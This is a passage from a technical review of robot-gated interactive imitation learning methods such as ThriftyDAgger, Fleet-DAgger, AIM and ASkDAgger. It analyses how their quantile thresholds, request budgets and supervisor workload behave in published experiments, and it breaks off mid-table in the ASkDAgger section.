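Li and colleagues ran into this problem with three other failure detectors that need new runs of the robot after every policy update. With 20 runs per update, they found calibration "highly unstable" and left all three out of their comparison on real robots.

Keeping every state the robot has visited makes the sample larger. By the end of training in the ring task, the robot had taken 5,847 actions under shared control, enough for 58 states above a 1% threshold. But many of those states came from earlier, clumsier versions of the policy, so although the larger sample reduces random error, it no longer matches the current robot's behavior.

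### When the algorithm recomputes the thresholds

After each episode, the algorithm returns control to the robot for the next one and recomputes the thresholds. It then retrains the policy on the supervisor's data and the Q-function on data from both the supervisor and the robot.

Because of this order, the thresholds lag behind the networks. In the next episode, the algorithm compares scores from the new networks with thresholds computed from the old ones. If retraining has brought the five policies closer together, novelty scores fall and the old threshold is too high, so the robot asks for help less often than the budget allows. *ASkDAgger* reports a similar problem with its own method. Uncertainty dropped quickly early in training, so without a correction the threshold was too high and the robot missed more failures than intended. The effect should be smaller in ThriftyDAgger because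 its lag lasts only one episode.

The description of the algorithm by Hoque and colleagues differs from their pseudocode in several places:

| Step | Description | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the first thresholds | Robot's states for risk and novelty, supervisor's states for action discrepancy | Supervisor's data for all four |
| Recomputing after an episode | All four thresholds | All except action discrepancy |
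| Running test episodes in the ring task | Every 2,000 steps, or roughly every 17 episodes | After every episode |

The choice of data for the first thresholds could matter a great deal. The five networks have trained on the supervisor's states and largely agree there, so a novelty threshold computed from those states will be low. Suppose a supervisor asks for calls at 1% of steps, and the 0.99 quantile of novelty on the demonstrations is 0.002. If 12% of the states that the robot reaches by itself score above 0.002, the threshold would be too low until the algorithm recomputed it from the robot's own states.

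Not recomputing the discrepancy threshold affects when interventions end. If the policy comes to match the supervisor more closely, a recomputed mean would fall and make the return test stricter, so a fixed threshold would let the robot regain control sooner. But interventions also add difficult states to the supervisor's data, so the policy's average error on that data may rise, in which case a fixed threshold would return control later.

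When the robot reaches a state and calls for help, the pseudocode stores that state with the supervisor's data, not the robot's. The robot's data from shared control therefore lacks the states that scored highest, which tends to lower a recomputed quantile. Test episodes without a supervisor still include such states, so the size of this effect depends on how often the algorithm runs them.

The instructions for the released code also define the budget differently. The paper describes it as a share of timesteps, but in the instructions Hoque and colleagues describe it as the target ratio of the number of switches to the number of autonomous actions. If the supervisor acts for 400 of 1,000 steps and the robot for 600, a budget of 1% allows ten calls under the paper's definition and six under the code's. The code's definition fits the algorithm better, since the robot can call the supervisor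 only while the robot is in control. With interventions as long as ThriftyDAgger's, the two definitions can give considerably different limits.

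## ThriftyDAgger in experiments: requests, workload and success

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger mainly on the simulated ring task, comparing it with behaviour cloning, SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and the human-gated HG-DAgger. They also ran one version without the novelty score and one without the risk score. Every interactive method had the same 30 demonstrations and 10,000 steps of shared control, and ThriftyDAgger's request budget α was 0.01. The supervisor used a keyboard, and the simulator paused until they pressed a key, so a slow response could not cause a failure.

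After training, each policy attempted the task 100 times alone and, except for behaviour cloning, 20 times with help available:

| Method | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 | Successful attempts during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 48 of 73 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 37 of 67 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 83 of 83 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 62 of 80 |
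| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 72 of 81 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 76 of 86 |

ThriftyDAgger leads HG-DAgger by 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 29 points. The interval accounts only for random variation among test attempts. The published totals match a single training run per method, so they don't show how much the results would vary across training runs or supervisors.

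The methods also learned from different amounts of human data. During shared control, the supervisor performed 4,153 actions for ThriftyDAgger, 1,705 for HG-DAgger and 996 for LazyDAgger. Behaviour cloning had 15 extra demonstrations, which added 1,317 state-action pairs. Some of ThriftyDAgger's advantage may come from having more examples. But the amount of data can't explain all the differences in success, because SafeDAgger received 1,540 human actions, more than LazyDAgger, and succeeded half as often.

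Hoque and colleagues conclude from the two reduced versions that both the novelty and risk scores are critical. Each version did much worse than the full method, but each also received fewer human actions, 2,555 without novelty and 936 without risk. A cleaner test would have given all three methods the same number of human actions. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the quantile thresholds. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger used hand-set thresholds, but they also used a different score, so we can't tell whether ThriftyDAgger would have done as well with well-chosen manual thresholds.

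### Misses and false alarms

A perfect result in 20 attempts with help is limited evidence of reliability, because a system that failed 14% of the time would still achieve it in about one in 20 such tests. In the larger training record, 10 of 86 attempts failed with ThriftyDAgger's switching rule in force, a residual risk of 12%. When the person was watching, none of the 83 attempts failed. The risk after training is probably lower than 12%, since the policy was still improving. The 10 failures may also include attempts that reached the 175-step limit while the supervisor was in control.

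False alarms were probably common. The trained robot made 27 requests in its 20 attempts with help, and the reported spread in requests per attempt implies that at least 17 attempts included a request. The same policy failed 27% of the time without help, which would be about 5 attempts in 20. So the supervisor probably answered an unnecessary request in about a dozen attempts. The budget makes this likely, because one request per 100 steps is about one per attempt.

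In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) measured false alarms directly by letting the robot finish each attempt without help and recording whether it would have asked for it. They rebuilt ThriftyDAgger with diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one. In 100 attempts at stacking cubes, the robot would have asked for help in 95% of the failures but also in 79% of the successes. On a pushing task, the figures were 100% and 98%. They set the novelty threshold from the training data, where the networks tend to agree, which may explain some of the false alarms.

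When two experts had demonstrated the pushing task, one turning the object clockwise and the other anticlockwise, ThriftyDAgger would have requested help in only 58% of the failures. The networks predict different turning directions even in familiar states, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this disagreement makes the system less sensitive to unfamiliar ones. A quantile threshold rises with the disagreement in the data used to set it, so an unfamiliar state needs more disagreement to trigger a request.

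Their results on learning are also less favourable. With the same number of demonstrations, ThriftyDAgger's final policy beat behaviour cloning in only two of eight simulated comparisons.

### Cable routing and block stacking

Hoque and colleagues also tested ThriftyDAgger on the cable-routing task, in which the surgical robot's only input is a small camera image. They collected 25 demonstrations and ran 1,500 steps of shared control, again with α = 0.01. Without help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10 and behaviour cloning's in none. The difference between ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be chance. With help available, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15 attempts, and each used six interventions in total. The supervisor performed 23 actions for ThriftyDAgger and 41 for HG-DAgger.

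In another simulated task, the arm had to place one block on another, with both blocks starting in random positions. HG-DAgger's policy succeeded without human help in 56 of 100 attempts, ThriftyDAgger's in 52 and LazyDAgger's in 40. The version of ThriftyDAgger without risk succeeded in 31, and the version without novelty in only 8. The results on the three tasks suggest that ThriftyDAgger's requests are about as useful for training as interventions chosen by a person who is watching, though they were clearly better only on the ring task.

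### Did the requests stay within the budget?

On the ring task, Hoque and colleagues report a switching rate of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, and call both approximately within the 1% budget. The two rates add up to 1.94%, close to the 2% that two separate 1% tests allow. The overall intervention rate was lower, at 84 interventions in 5,847 robot actions, or 1.44%. The figures would agree if some states crossed both thresholds and Hoque and colleagues counted those states in both rates.

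Their appendix makes it possible to calculate the same rate for the other tasks:

| Task | Scores in use | Requests | Robot actions | Requests per 100 robot actions | Requests per 100 steps, human or robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Both | 84 | 5,847 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Ring | Risk only | 60 | 7,445 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ring | Novelty only | 87 | 9,064 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Blocks | Both | 153 | 5,804 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
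| Blocks | Risk only | 37 | 8,078 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Blocks | Novelty only | 109 | 9,159 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Cable | Both | 27 | 1,153 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

With a single score, the rate was near or below 1% on both simulated tasks. It was higher on every task with both scores, and on blocks and cable it exceeded even 2% of robot actions. High scores must therefore have been more common in the states the robot met than in the states used to set the thresholds. The small samples or the retraining of the networks after each threshold update could have caused this, but the totals don't show which did.

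The ring experiment kept to its budget under the paper's definition, with requests at no more than 1% of all steps. The released code instead counts requests as a share of the robot's own actions, and by that measure they exceeded the supervisor's target by almost 50%.

### The supervisor's workload

Across all shared control on the ring task, the supervisor intervened 84 times under ThriftyDAgger and took 4,153 actions, which is about 49 per intervention and about 42% of the steps. These figures exclude the actions in the original demonstrations, which the published totals include.

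The burden formula given earlier charges L steps for each intervention plus one for each human action. It is normally an average per attempt, but the methods made different numbers of attempts, so it is simpler to compare them over the whole 10,000 steps:

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Actions per intervention | Human share of steps | Burden, L = 0 | Burden, L = 30 | Burden, L = 100 |
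|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 5 | 15% | 1,540 | 11,560 | 34,940 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 12 | 10% | 996 | 3,456 | 9,196 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 14 | 17% | 1,705 | 5,425 | 14,105 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 49 | 42% | 4,153 | 6,673 | 12,553 |

ThriftyDAgger costs less than SafeDAgger when

84L + 4,153 < 334L + 1,540

which means a delay of more than about 10 steps. For HG-DAgger, the same calculation gives about 61 steps. LazyDAgger made fewer interventions and used fewer human actions, so it costs less than ThriftyDAgger at any delay. On block stacking, the delays were shorter, about 4 steps for SafeDAgger and 28 for HG-DAgger, and LazyDAgger was again always cheaper.

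LazyDAgger's burden on the human is low partly because it failed to request help at times when it needed it. Only 37 of its training attempts on the ring task succeeded, compared with 76 for ThriftyDAgger. Per success, LazyDAgger used 2.2 interventions and 27 human actions, while ThriftyDAgger used 1.1 interventions and 55 human actions. ThriftyDAgger therefore has the lower burden per success once the delay per intervention exceeds about 25 steps.

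The comparison with HG-DAgger also changes if watching counts as work. HG-DAgger's supervisor had to watch all 10,000 steps, so its burden becomes 124L + 10,000, which is more than ThriftyDAgger's at any delay.

### One person and three robots

Hoque and colleagues studied the burden of watching more directly by asking ten people, some with no experience of robotics, to supervise three simulated robots performing the ring task. Under the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. If several robots needed help, the participant helped them in the order their requests arrived. Under HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots instead of playing the game. Each participant used all four methods in random order, for 350 timesteps per method.

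| Method | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Interventions | Human actions | Steps each robot spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | – | 10.6 | 198 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 22.1 | 234 | 38 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 10.0 | 220 | 37 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 179 | 26 |

ThriftyDAgger led to 80% more completed tasks and 58% more card pairs than the next best method. The standard deviation in completed tasks was about two for each method, so a lead of four tasks is substantial for ten participants. ThriftyDAgger required the fewest human actions in this experiment, although it had required the most when training on a single robot. Its request rate was almost exactly 1% of robot actions.

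HG-DAgger performed much worse than in the single-robot experiment, where no training attempt failed. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people struggled to watch three robots at once. Participants also rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. With SafeDAgger, they felt the robot kept asking for help in very similar states. Each session lasted only 10 to 13 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day.

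Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants were controlling a robot for about half of the 350 timesteps. Each robot needed about 60 human actions, so at the same rate six robots would take up all of the supervisor's time, and requests would start to pile up.

### Other budgets

Hoque and colleagues didn't vary the budget α and left its effect on performance to future work, so their experiments don't show what a supervisor would gain by accepting a budget of 5% instead of 1%, or lose by insisting on 0.2%. This is a large gap because the ability to choose the budget is the main practical advantage of *ThriftyDAgger* over earlier methods.

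Later work fills only part of this gap. Li and colleagues tried 43 quantile settings for ThriftyDAgger's scores on four simulated tasks to measure how well and how early the scores detect failures. They took the scores from a policy that had finished training, so the test doesn't show how the budget affects learning. On every task, their own progress-based rule reached a higher maximum accuracy than ThriftyDAgger did at any setting. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* uses a version of ThriftyDAgger for simulated driving with separate settings for the novelty score (0.05) and the risk score (0.01).

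Li and colleagues also trained real robots with ThriftyDAgger over two rounds of human corrections, testing the policy alone in 20 attempts after each round:

| Task | Before corrections | After two rounds, ThriftyDAgger | After two rounds, progress-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 65% | 55% | 80% |
| Put marker in cup | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to bowl | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 80% | 90% |

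One attempt changes the success rate by five percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. Li and colleagues saw ThriftyDAgger call for help often during attempts that were going well, especially in early rounds. After every call in their experiments, the person kept control until the attempt ended, so a false alarm created a lot of unnecessary work and ThriftyDAgger's rule for returning control was never used.

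### Fleet-DAgger: ranking robots for a few supervisors

Companies such as Waymo and Amazon already have remote operators who take over when a robot gets stuck. According to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), these companies have had to rely on ad hoc rules to decide when a robot should cede control. A threshold for each robot doesn't determine which robots get help when requests outnumber operators. A queue like the one in the three-robot study can leave a robot that is about to fail waiting behind one that is merely uncertain.

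In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm that gives every robot a priority score at each timestep and assigns people by rank. A person who starts helping a robot stays for a minimum time, which was five steps in the simulations, and stays longer if the robot still has high priority. Anyone who is free goes to the highest-ranked robot without help. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help, even if people are idle.

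Suppose two supervisors are free and four robots have uncertainty scores of 0.30, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.02. If the algorithm sets scores below 0.05 to zero, the robots at 0.30 and 0.11 get help and the other two continue alone. A third free supervisor would help the robot at 0.07, but not the one at 0.02, whose score is now zero.

Ranking therefore acts as a quantile threshold across the fleet. With 10 people and 100 robots, if more than ten robots qualify for help and everyone is free to move, the ten robots with the highest scores get help. The threshold is then the 0.9 quantile of the fleet's current scores, and it changes at every step. People can control at most 10% of the robots at any time, whereas ThriftyDAgger's budget doesn't limit the human share of control. But under ranking, a robot's residual risk depends on how much trouble the other robots are in. The method also still uses hand-set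 cutoffs to decide which robots qualify for help. The uncertainty cutoff was 0.05 in two simulated tasks and 0.15 in another.

The best-performing priority rule, C.U.R., gives first priority to robots that have failed and need a physical reset, then to robots with high uncertainty (measured by disagreement between policies), and then to robots at high risk of a failure that would require a reset. At the start of training, however, the rule leaves failed robots idle so that people can spend their time demonstrating, because resetting a robot with a poor policy would only give it another chance to fail.

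To compare such rules, Hoque and colleagues defined return on human effort as the expected value of

(M / N) × R / (1 + H)

where M is the number of people, N the number of robots, R the fleet's total reward and H the total time people spend helping. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and H was in hundreds of timesteps. If 10 people spend 50,000 steps helping 100 robots complete 800 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 800 / 501, or about 0.16. Because of the factor M, a company that hired ten more people and never used them would double its score, so the measure works best for comparing rules with the same staff. It also charges nothing for switching. The model assumes that people can move between robots instantly and always understand what is going on, which is the case L = 0 in the burden formula.

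The main experiments used 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors for 10,000 steps, with trained policies in place of the human supervisors. The three tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and turning a cube in a robot hand. In all three, C.U.R. had the most successes during training and the highest return on human effort, up to 8.8 times that of other rules.

The ranking was less clear when Hoque and colleagues tested what the robots had learned. They ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps with no help except resets, and counted completed tasks:

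| Rule during training | Two legs | Four legs | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random priority | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertainty, then resets | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| ThriftyDAgger's scores, then resets | – | – | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

In the hand task, robots that received help at random learned more than robots that received help based on any of the scores. The random rule used about as much human time as C.U.R., so a lack of help doesn't explain C.U.R.'s worse result. A score that is good at finding robots in trouble may be less good at finding the examples they learn most from. The comparison doesn't test ThriftyDAgger's thresholds, because the fleet version combined its novelty and risk scores into one number and compared that with a hand-set cutoff.

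Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of people overseeing 100 robots from 1 to 50. In the walking tasks, 50 people achieved little more than 25 did, while a single person did almost nothing but reset fallen robots. A minimum intervention of five steps gave a higher return than a minimum of one step or of 20 or more. Long interventions tied people up and may also have taught the robots less, because the person eventually demonstrates what to do in states the robot would not have reached by itself. The same could be true of ThriftyDAgger's 49-action interventions, although a realistic switching delay would favour longer interventions than these simulations did.

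C.U.R.'s advantage over the other rules shrank to a small margin when two real people helped four robot arms push blocks to target positions. Hoque and colleagues think one reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which makes the policy uncertain where no help is needed. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with a policy that can represent several ways of doing a task and a measure of uncertainty designed for that policy. In a physical block-pushing task, they reported a return on human effort 4.5 times as high as that of earlier methods.

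*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes a robot fleet in which the supervisor has more say over handoffs. An alarm prompts the supervisor to watch the robot, then decide whether to take over. The system retrains its anomaly predictors along with the policy after each round of deployment, so the alarms can change as the robots improve.

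## AIM: a quantile recomputed as the agent learns

ThriftyDAgger's novelty score measures how much several policies disagree, which is only an indirect sign that the supervisor would act differently. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) learns its score from differences between the agent's actions and the supervisor's. It still calls the supervisor when the score exceeds a quantile, which it recomputes throughout training. Haoyuan Cai, Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou, who introduced AIM in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that requests for help become rarer as the agent becomes competent, but their threshold formula does not guarantee this.

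### A value function for departures from the expert

Training starts with human-gated control for the first one or two attempts at the task. AIM stores the supervisor's steps in one dataset and the agent's steps in another. After this warm-up, the agent decides when to call the supervisor.

The score is a function Q(s, a) of a state and an action. Cai and colleagues call it a proxy Q-function because it resembles the Q-functions of reinforcement learning but does not estimate a reward. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is

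J₁ = E[(Q(s, a_h) + 1)²] + E[f × (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²]

where s is a state from the supervisor's data, a_h is the supervisor's action there, and a_r is the action the current agent would take. The factor f is 1 if ‖a_r − a_h‖² exceeds a tolerance ε, and 0 otherwise. The first term pulls the value of the supervisor's action towards −1. The second pulls the value of the agent's action towards +1 wherever the two actions differ by more than ε. When they are close, the second term vanishes, and the agent's action tends to get a low value because it resembles one labelled −1.

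These labels exist only in states where the supervisor has acted. The second loss spreads them to earlier states by temporal-difference learning, which trains the value of each step to match the discounted value of the next one:

J₂ = E[(Q(s, a) − γ × max Q(s′, a′))²]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over possible actions a′, and γ is 0.99. The loss contains no reward, so all the values come from the +1 and −1 labels. If a step leads to a value of +1 after 20 more steps, and no other label interferes, its value approaches 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The agent can therefore call for help before it makes the mistake. Cai and colleagues adapted this idea from *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), which describes PVP, a human-gated method.

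As written, the maximum picks the most alarming action in the next state, even if the agent would never choose it. The two losses can therefore conflict, because the first pulls the value of the supervisor's action towards −1, while the second pulls it towards 0.99 if any action in the next state has a value of +1. Spreading the values through the second loss still helped in the driving test described below, where removing that loss cut the agent's success rate from 0.82 to 0.57.

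### The threshold and the states behind it

The agent calls the supervisor when Q(s, a_r) > β. Cai and colleagues write δ for the request budget and set

β = the (1 − δ) quantile of Q(s, a_r) over the states in the agent's data

To compute β, AIM rescores the stored states with the latest policy and Q-function. This avoids the lag in ThriftyDAgger, which compares new scores with a threshold computed from older networks. (ASkDAgger, covered in the next section, instead corrects outdated scores by regression.) But rescoring does not change which states are in the pool, and many of them date from earlier versions of the agent, as in ThriftyDAgger.

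According to the paper's text, AIM recomputes β, the threshold for calling the human, after each human demonstration, but in the pseudocode it does so after every step the agent takes. Control returns to the agent when ‖a_r − a_h‖² is at most ε, the average squared difference over the supervisor's data at the end of the warm-up. Unlike β, ε stays fixed in the pseudocode.

### Tests in driving and a grid world

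Cai and colleagues tested AIM with δ = 0.05 on two simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to reach its destination through heavy traffic, with 50 maps for training and another 50 for testing. In the second, an agent that saw only a 7 × 7 patch of a grid had to find and open a series of doors to reach a goal.

Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. For human-gated methods, every step counted because the expert had to watch throughout. For robot-gated methods, only the steps the expert performed counted. The success rates below are for the trained agent acting alone:

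| Method | Driving: success | Driving: expert steps / all steps | Grid: success | Grid: expert steps / all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.33 | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 / 2,000 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.61 | 900 / 2,000 | 0.20 | 200 / 2,000 |
| PVP | 0.62 | 400 / 2,000 | 0.34 | 200 / 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 0.60 | 2,000 / 3,600 | 0.38 | 2,000 / 5,600 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.58 | 2,000 / 9,500 | 0.42 | 2,000 / 7,400 |
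| AIM | 0.82 | 1,900 / 7,700 | 0.63 | 400 / 4,400 |
| The expert itself | 0.84 | – | 0.78 | – |

AIM nearly matched the expert at driving. Its lead over ThriftyDAgger is large compared with the variation across the five driving runs (standard deviations of 0.06 for AIM and 0.03 for ThriftyDAgger). The driving figures average the best checkpoint from each run, so every method looks somewhat better than it would at a typical checkpoint.

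The comparison is better evidence about AIM's score than about its threshold. Cai and colleagues criticise earlier methods for their fixed thresholds, but their version of ThriftyDAgger also used quantiles and recomputed them at regular intervals. AIM's score does seem to find useful states. Throughout training, AIM's agent departed from the expert less often than ThriftyDAgger's did in situations where the expert braked or turned sharply. New agents trained from scratch on only the demonstrations AIM had requested also did about as well as agents trained on PVP's interventions, which had required constant watching.

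Cai and colleagues report on their project page that AIM reduces expert takeover by 40%. In driving, however, AIM used 1,900 expert steps in total and ThriftyDAgger used 2,000, a reduction of only 5%, so the 40% presumably describes how much sooner AIM reaches a given level of performance.

The experts in both tasks were trained policies. Cai and colleagues chose them because experiments with people are slow and vary a lot between trials. They acknowledge that AIM assumes an expert who acts correctly. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, give reason to doubt that assumption. They had eight people supervise simulated robot arms and compared each correction with the best action available. On average, the corrections implied 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations.

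People also corrected the robot towards a way of doing the task that differed from the one it eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. AIM would then label the robot's own grasp +1 and might call for help when none was needed. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test AIM, but they found that the ranking of other learning methods changed with the model of human behaviour used in simulation, so AIM's lead might also change with real supervisors.

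### Why a 5% budget led to a 24% expert share

In the driving test, δ was 0.05, but the expert performed 24% of the steps. The length of the interventions can explain this gap, as it can in ThriftyDAgger's ring task.

The agent took about 5,800 steps and the expert 1,900. If 5% of the agent's steps triggered a request, there were 290 requests, each followed by an average of 6.6 expert actions. The earlier formula for the human share, rI / (1 + rI), then gives 0.33 / 1.33, or about 25%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. In the grid world, 200 requests, each followed by two expert actions, would account for the expert's 9% share.

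The published tables do not include the number of requests, so the true rate could differ. For example, 580 requests averaging 3.3 actions would give the same driving totals. Some expert steps may also come from the warm-up, which lasts 200 steps by default in the released code, metadriverse's *Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM)* (2025).

### Frozen and recomputed thresholds

Threshold drift is a change in the threshold, or in what a fixed threshold means, as the agent, its data or its surroundings change. If the threshold is frozen, the request rate changes. Recomputing the threshold as a quantile of current scores keeps the request rate constant by adjusting the threshold instead.

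The robot in *WISER-RL* (Wong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) samples eight possible action sequences and computes a disagreement score between 0 and 1. When a running average of this score crosses a threshold, a controller based on a language model takes over for the rest of the episode. The median score fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.6 between the first and ninth rounds of training. A threshold frozen at 0.8 would start near the median and end above it, so takeovers would become rarer. A threshold reset to the median each round would fall to 0.6, and about half the scores would still exceed it.

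To see what this means for residual risk, suppose that the agent visits 1,000 states, each in a separate attempt, and would fail from 100 of them if left alone. The score ranks states perfectly, and the threshold starts at the 0.95 quantile. It catches the 50 highest-scoring failures and misses the other 50. Later the agent improves and would fail from only 10 states, or it moves to a harder environment and would fail from 200. In each case, half of the states that lead to failure still score above the original threshold, and safe states always score below it:

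| Failures without help, per 1,000 states | Frozen: requests | Frozen: misses | Recomputed: requests | Recomputed: misses | Recomputed: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (at the start) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 (after training) | 5 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 200 (harder environment) | 100 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 0 |

When the environment becomes harder, the recomputed threshold limits the demands on the supervisor's time but misses more failures. After training, it catches every failure, but four-fifths of its requests are false alarms. The frozen threshold catches half of the failures in every row, but in a harder environment it can produce more requests than the supervisor can handle.

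A frozen threshold also depends on the score keeping its meaning. Disagreement between policies can fall because they have all learned the same mistake, and the agent would then stop calling for help while still being dangerous. A score based on outcomes is less prone to this problem. *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that records how often its predictions have come true under similar conditions and stops relying on them when its estimate of their reliability drops below a frozen threshold. In a test on a real robot arm, new failures pushed a previously high estimate below the threshold, and the robot stopped relying on the prediction before its next action. In such cases the system looks again or plans less far ahead, without calling a person.

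A quantile can also be computed from data other than the agent's own states. In Diff-DAgger, Lee and colleagues reset the threshold at every policy update, using a quantile of the policy's losses on the expert's training data. If the agent's states come to resemble that data, the share of them above the threshold falls towards the share of training examples above it, which is 1% for a 0.99 quantile. The request rate can therefore start high and decline towards a floor. Lee and colleagues also require several consecutive high scores before the robot requests help, which lowers the rate further.

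### The ratchet

Recomputing a quantile from the agent's own states can raise the request rate if the calculation excludes the states that triggered requests. AIM's pseudocode, like ThriftyDAgger's, excludes them by adding them only to the supervisor's data and computing the next threshold from the agent's data.

As a simplified case, suppose that the policy, the score and the environment never change, and that each state is an independent draw from the same distribution. The first pool comes from the agent running alone. Each later pool contains only the states the agent handled in the latest round, all of which scored below the previous threshold.

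Let u_k be the share of original scores below the threshold after k rounds. The first threshold leaves a share α above it, so u₁ = 1 − α. The next pool covers only the part of the distribution below that threshold, and the new threshold cuts off the top α of what remains. Therefore

u_k = (1 − α) × u_(k−1), which gives u_k = (1 − α)^k

The threshold after k rounds is the (1 − α)^k quantile of the original scores, and the agent requests help in a share 1 − (1 − α)^k of the states it meets:

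| Rounds | Request rate, α = 0.05 | Request rate, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

At α = 0.05, the agent would ask for help in more than half of states after 14 rounds, even though its ability had not changed. The threshold meets the budget on its own pool every time, so checking it against the pool would not reveal the problem.

AIM keeps its old states, which slows the ratchet. Suppose that the pool starts with n₀ unfiltered states and has grown to n. The (1 − α)n states below the threshold are spread evenly over the lowest share u of the original distribution. Adding one more state below the threshold means that α more of the pool must lie above it, so u has to fall by αu / ((1 − α)n). Adding up these small steps gives

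u = (1 − α) × (n₀ / n)^(α / (1 − α))

With α = 0.05, the request rate rises from 5% to 8% when the pool has doubled, 16% when it has grown tenfold and 25% when it has grown a hundredfold. AIM's real pool also differs in that, when an intervention ends, it gains the state in which the agent regains control, whatever that state's score. This could weaken the ratchet further if those states score highly.

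An engineer can avoid the ratchet by keeping the score of every state in which the agent applied the calling test while in control, including states that triggered a request. This needs no extra human work, since the agent has already computed the scores.

### Do AIM's requests decline?

Cai and colleagues argue that the agent asks for help less often as it comes to match the expert, because f becomes 0 in more states and the average value of Q falls towards −1. This does not follow, since β is a quantile of the same values and falls with them. Immediately after an update, 5% of the pool lies above β, barring ties, however skilled the agent is. The metadriverse instructions for the released code fit this reading better than the paper's argument does, since they describe δ as an "intended switch-to-human frequency" that the user can choose.

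But requests did disappear in a simple driving test. On a straight road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM's agent called for help near both after 2,000 training steps. It had stopped calling at the roadblock after 3,000 steps and stopped calling altogether by 4,000. ThriftyDAgger's agent was still calling near the cones and the roadblock.

Old states in the pool could explain this. Suppose 1,000 states from early, clumsy driving score higher than anything the trained agent now meets. While the pool contains fewer than 20,000 states, those 1,000 make up more than 5% of it, so the threshold lies among them and the agent never calls. Calls would resume as the pool grew beyond 20,000. At 40,000 states, the top 5% is 2,000 states, including 1,000 of the 39,000 newer ones. The agent would then call at about 2.6% of steps if its latest states scored like the other newer ones, and the rate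 would climb towards 5% as the pool kept growing. AIM's main driving run, with about 5,800 agent steps, would have been too short to show this recovery.

The timing of updates could have the same effect. If AIM recomputes β only after a demonstration, as the text describes, Q can fall below β in every state the agent visits. The agent then stops requesting demonstrations, so β stays fixed and requests may never resume. This cannot happen under the pseudocode, which updates β at every step.

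Tied scores may also explain the low expert share in the grid world. The agent repeatedly sees the same small patches, and identical patches with the same action get the same score. If more than 5% of the pool shares the highest score, β equals that score, so a state can exceed β only by scoring higher than everything in the pool.

The main driving test gives only weak support for a lasting decline. Cai and colleagues report that AIM's expert intervened less often than ThriftyDAgger's during the first 4,000 steps. But over all of training, the expert's share was 24% for AIM and 21% for ThriftyDAgger.

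## ASkDAgger: a threshold adjusted to catch a chosen share of failures

*ASkDAgger* (2025), by Jelle Luijkx, Zlatan Ajanović, Laura Ferranti and Jens Kober, introduces a method that lets the supervisor choose what share of failures to catch. The number of requests follows from that choice. With ThriftyDAgger and AIM, the supervisor instead chooses how often to be called and accepts however many failures are missed. Luijkx and colleagues criticise ThriftyDAgger for keeping the same request rate however well the robot performs.

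### Three possible targets

The supervisor can set a target for any one of three quantities:

| Target | Definition | Suits tasks where |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of the robot's bad plans that trigger a request | Misses are costly |
| Specificity | Share of the robot's sound plans that do not trigger a request | False alarms are costly |
| System success rate | Share of all plans that do not end in a miss | The overall result matters most |

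A sensitivity target does not fix the residual risk. If a share f of the robot's plans would fail and the supervisor always succeeds when asked, the residual risk at sensitivity S is f(1 − S). It therefore depends on how good the robot is, as does the sensitivity needed to reach a given success rate:

| Plans that would fail | Residual risk at 90% sensitivity | Sensitivity needed for 95% success |
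|---|---|---|
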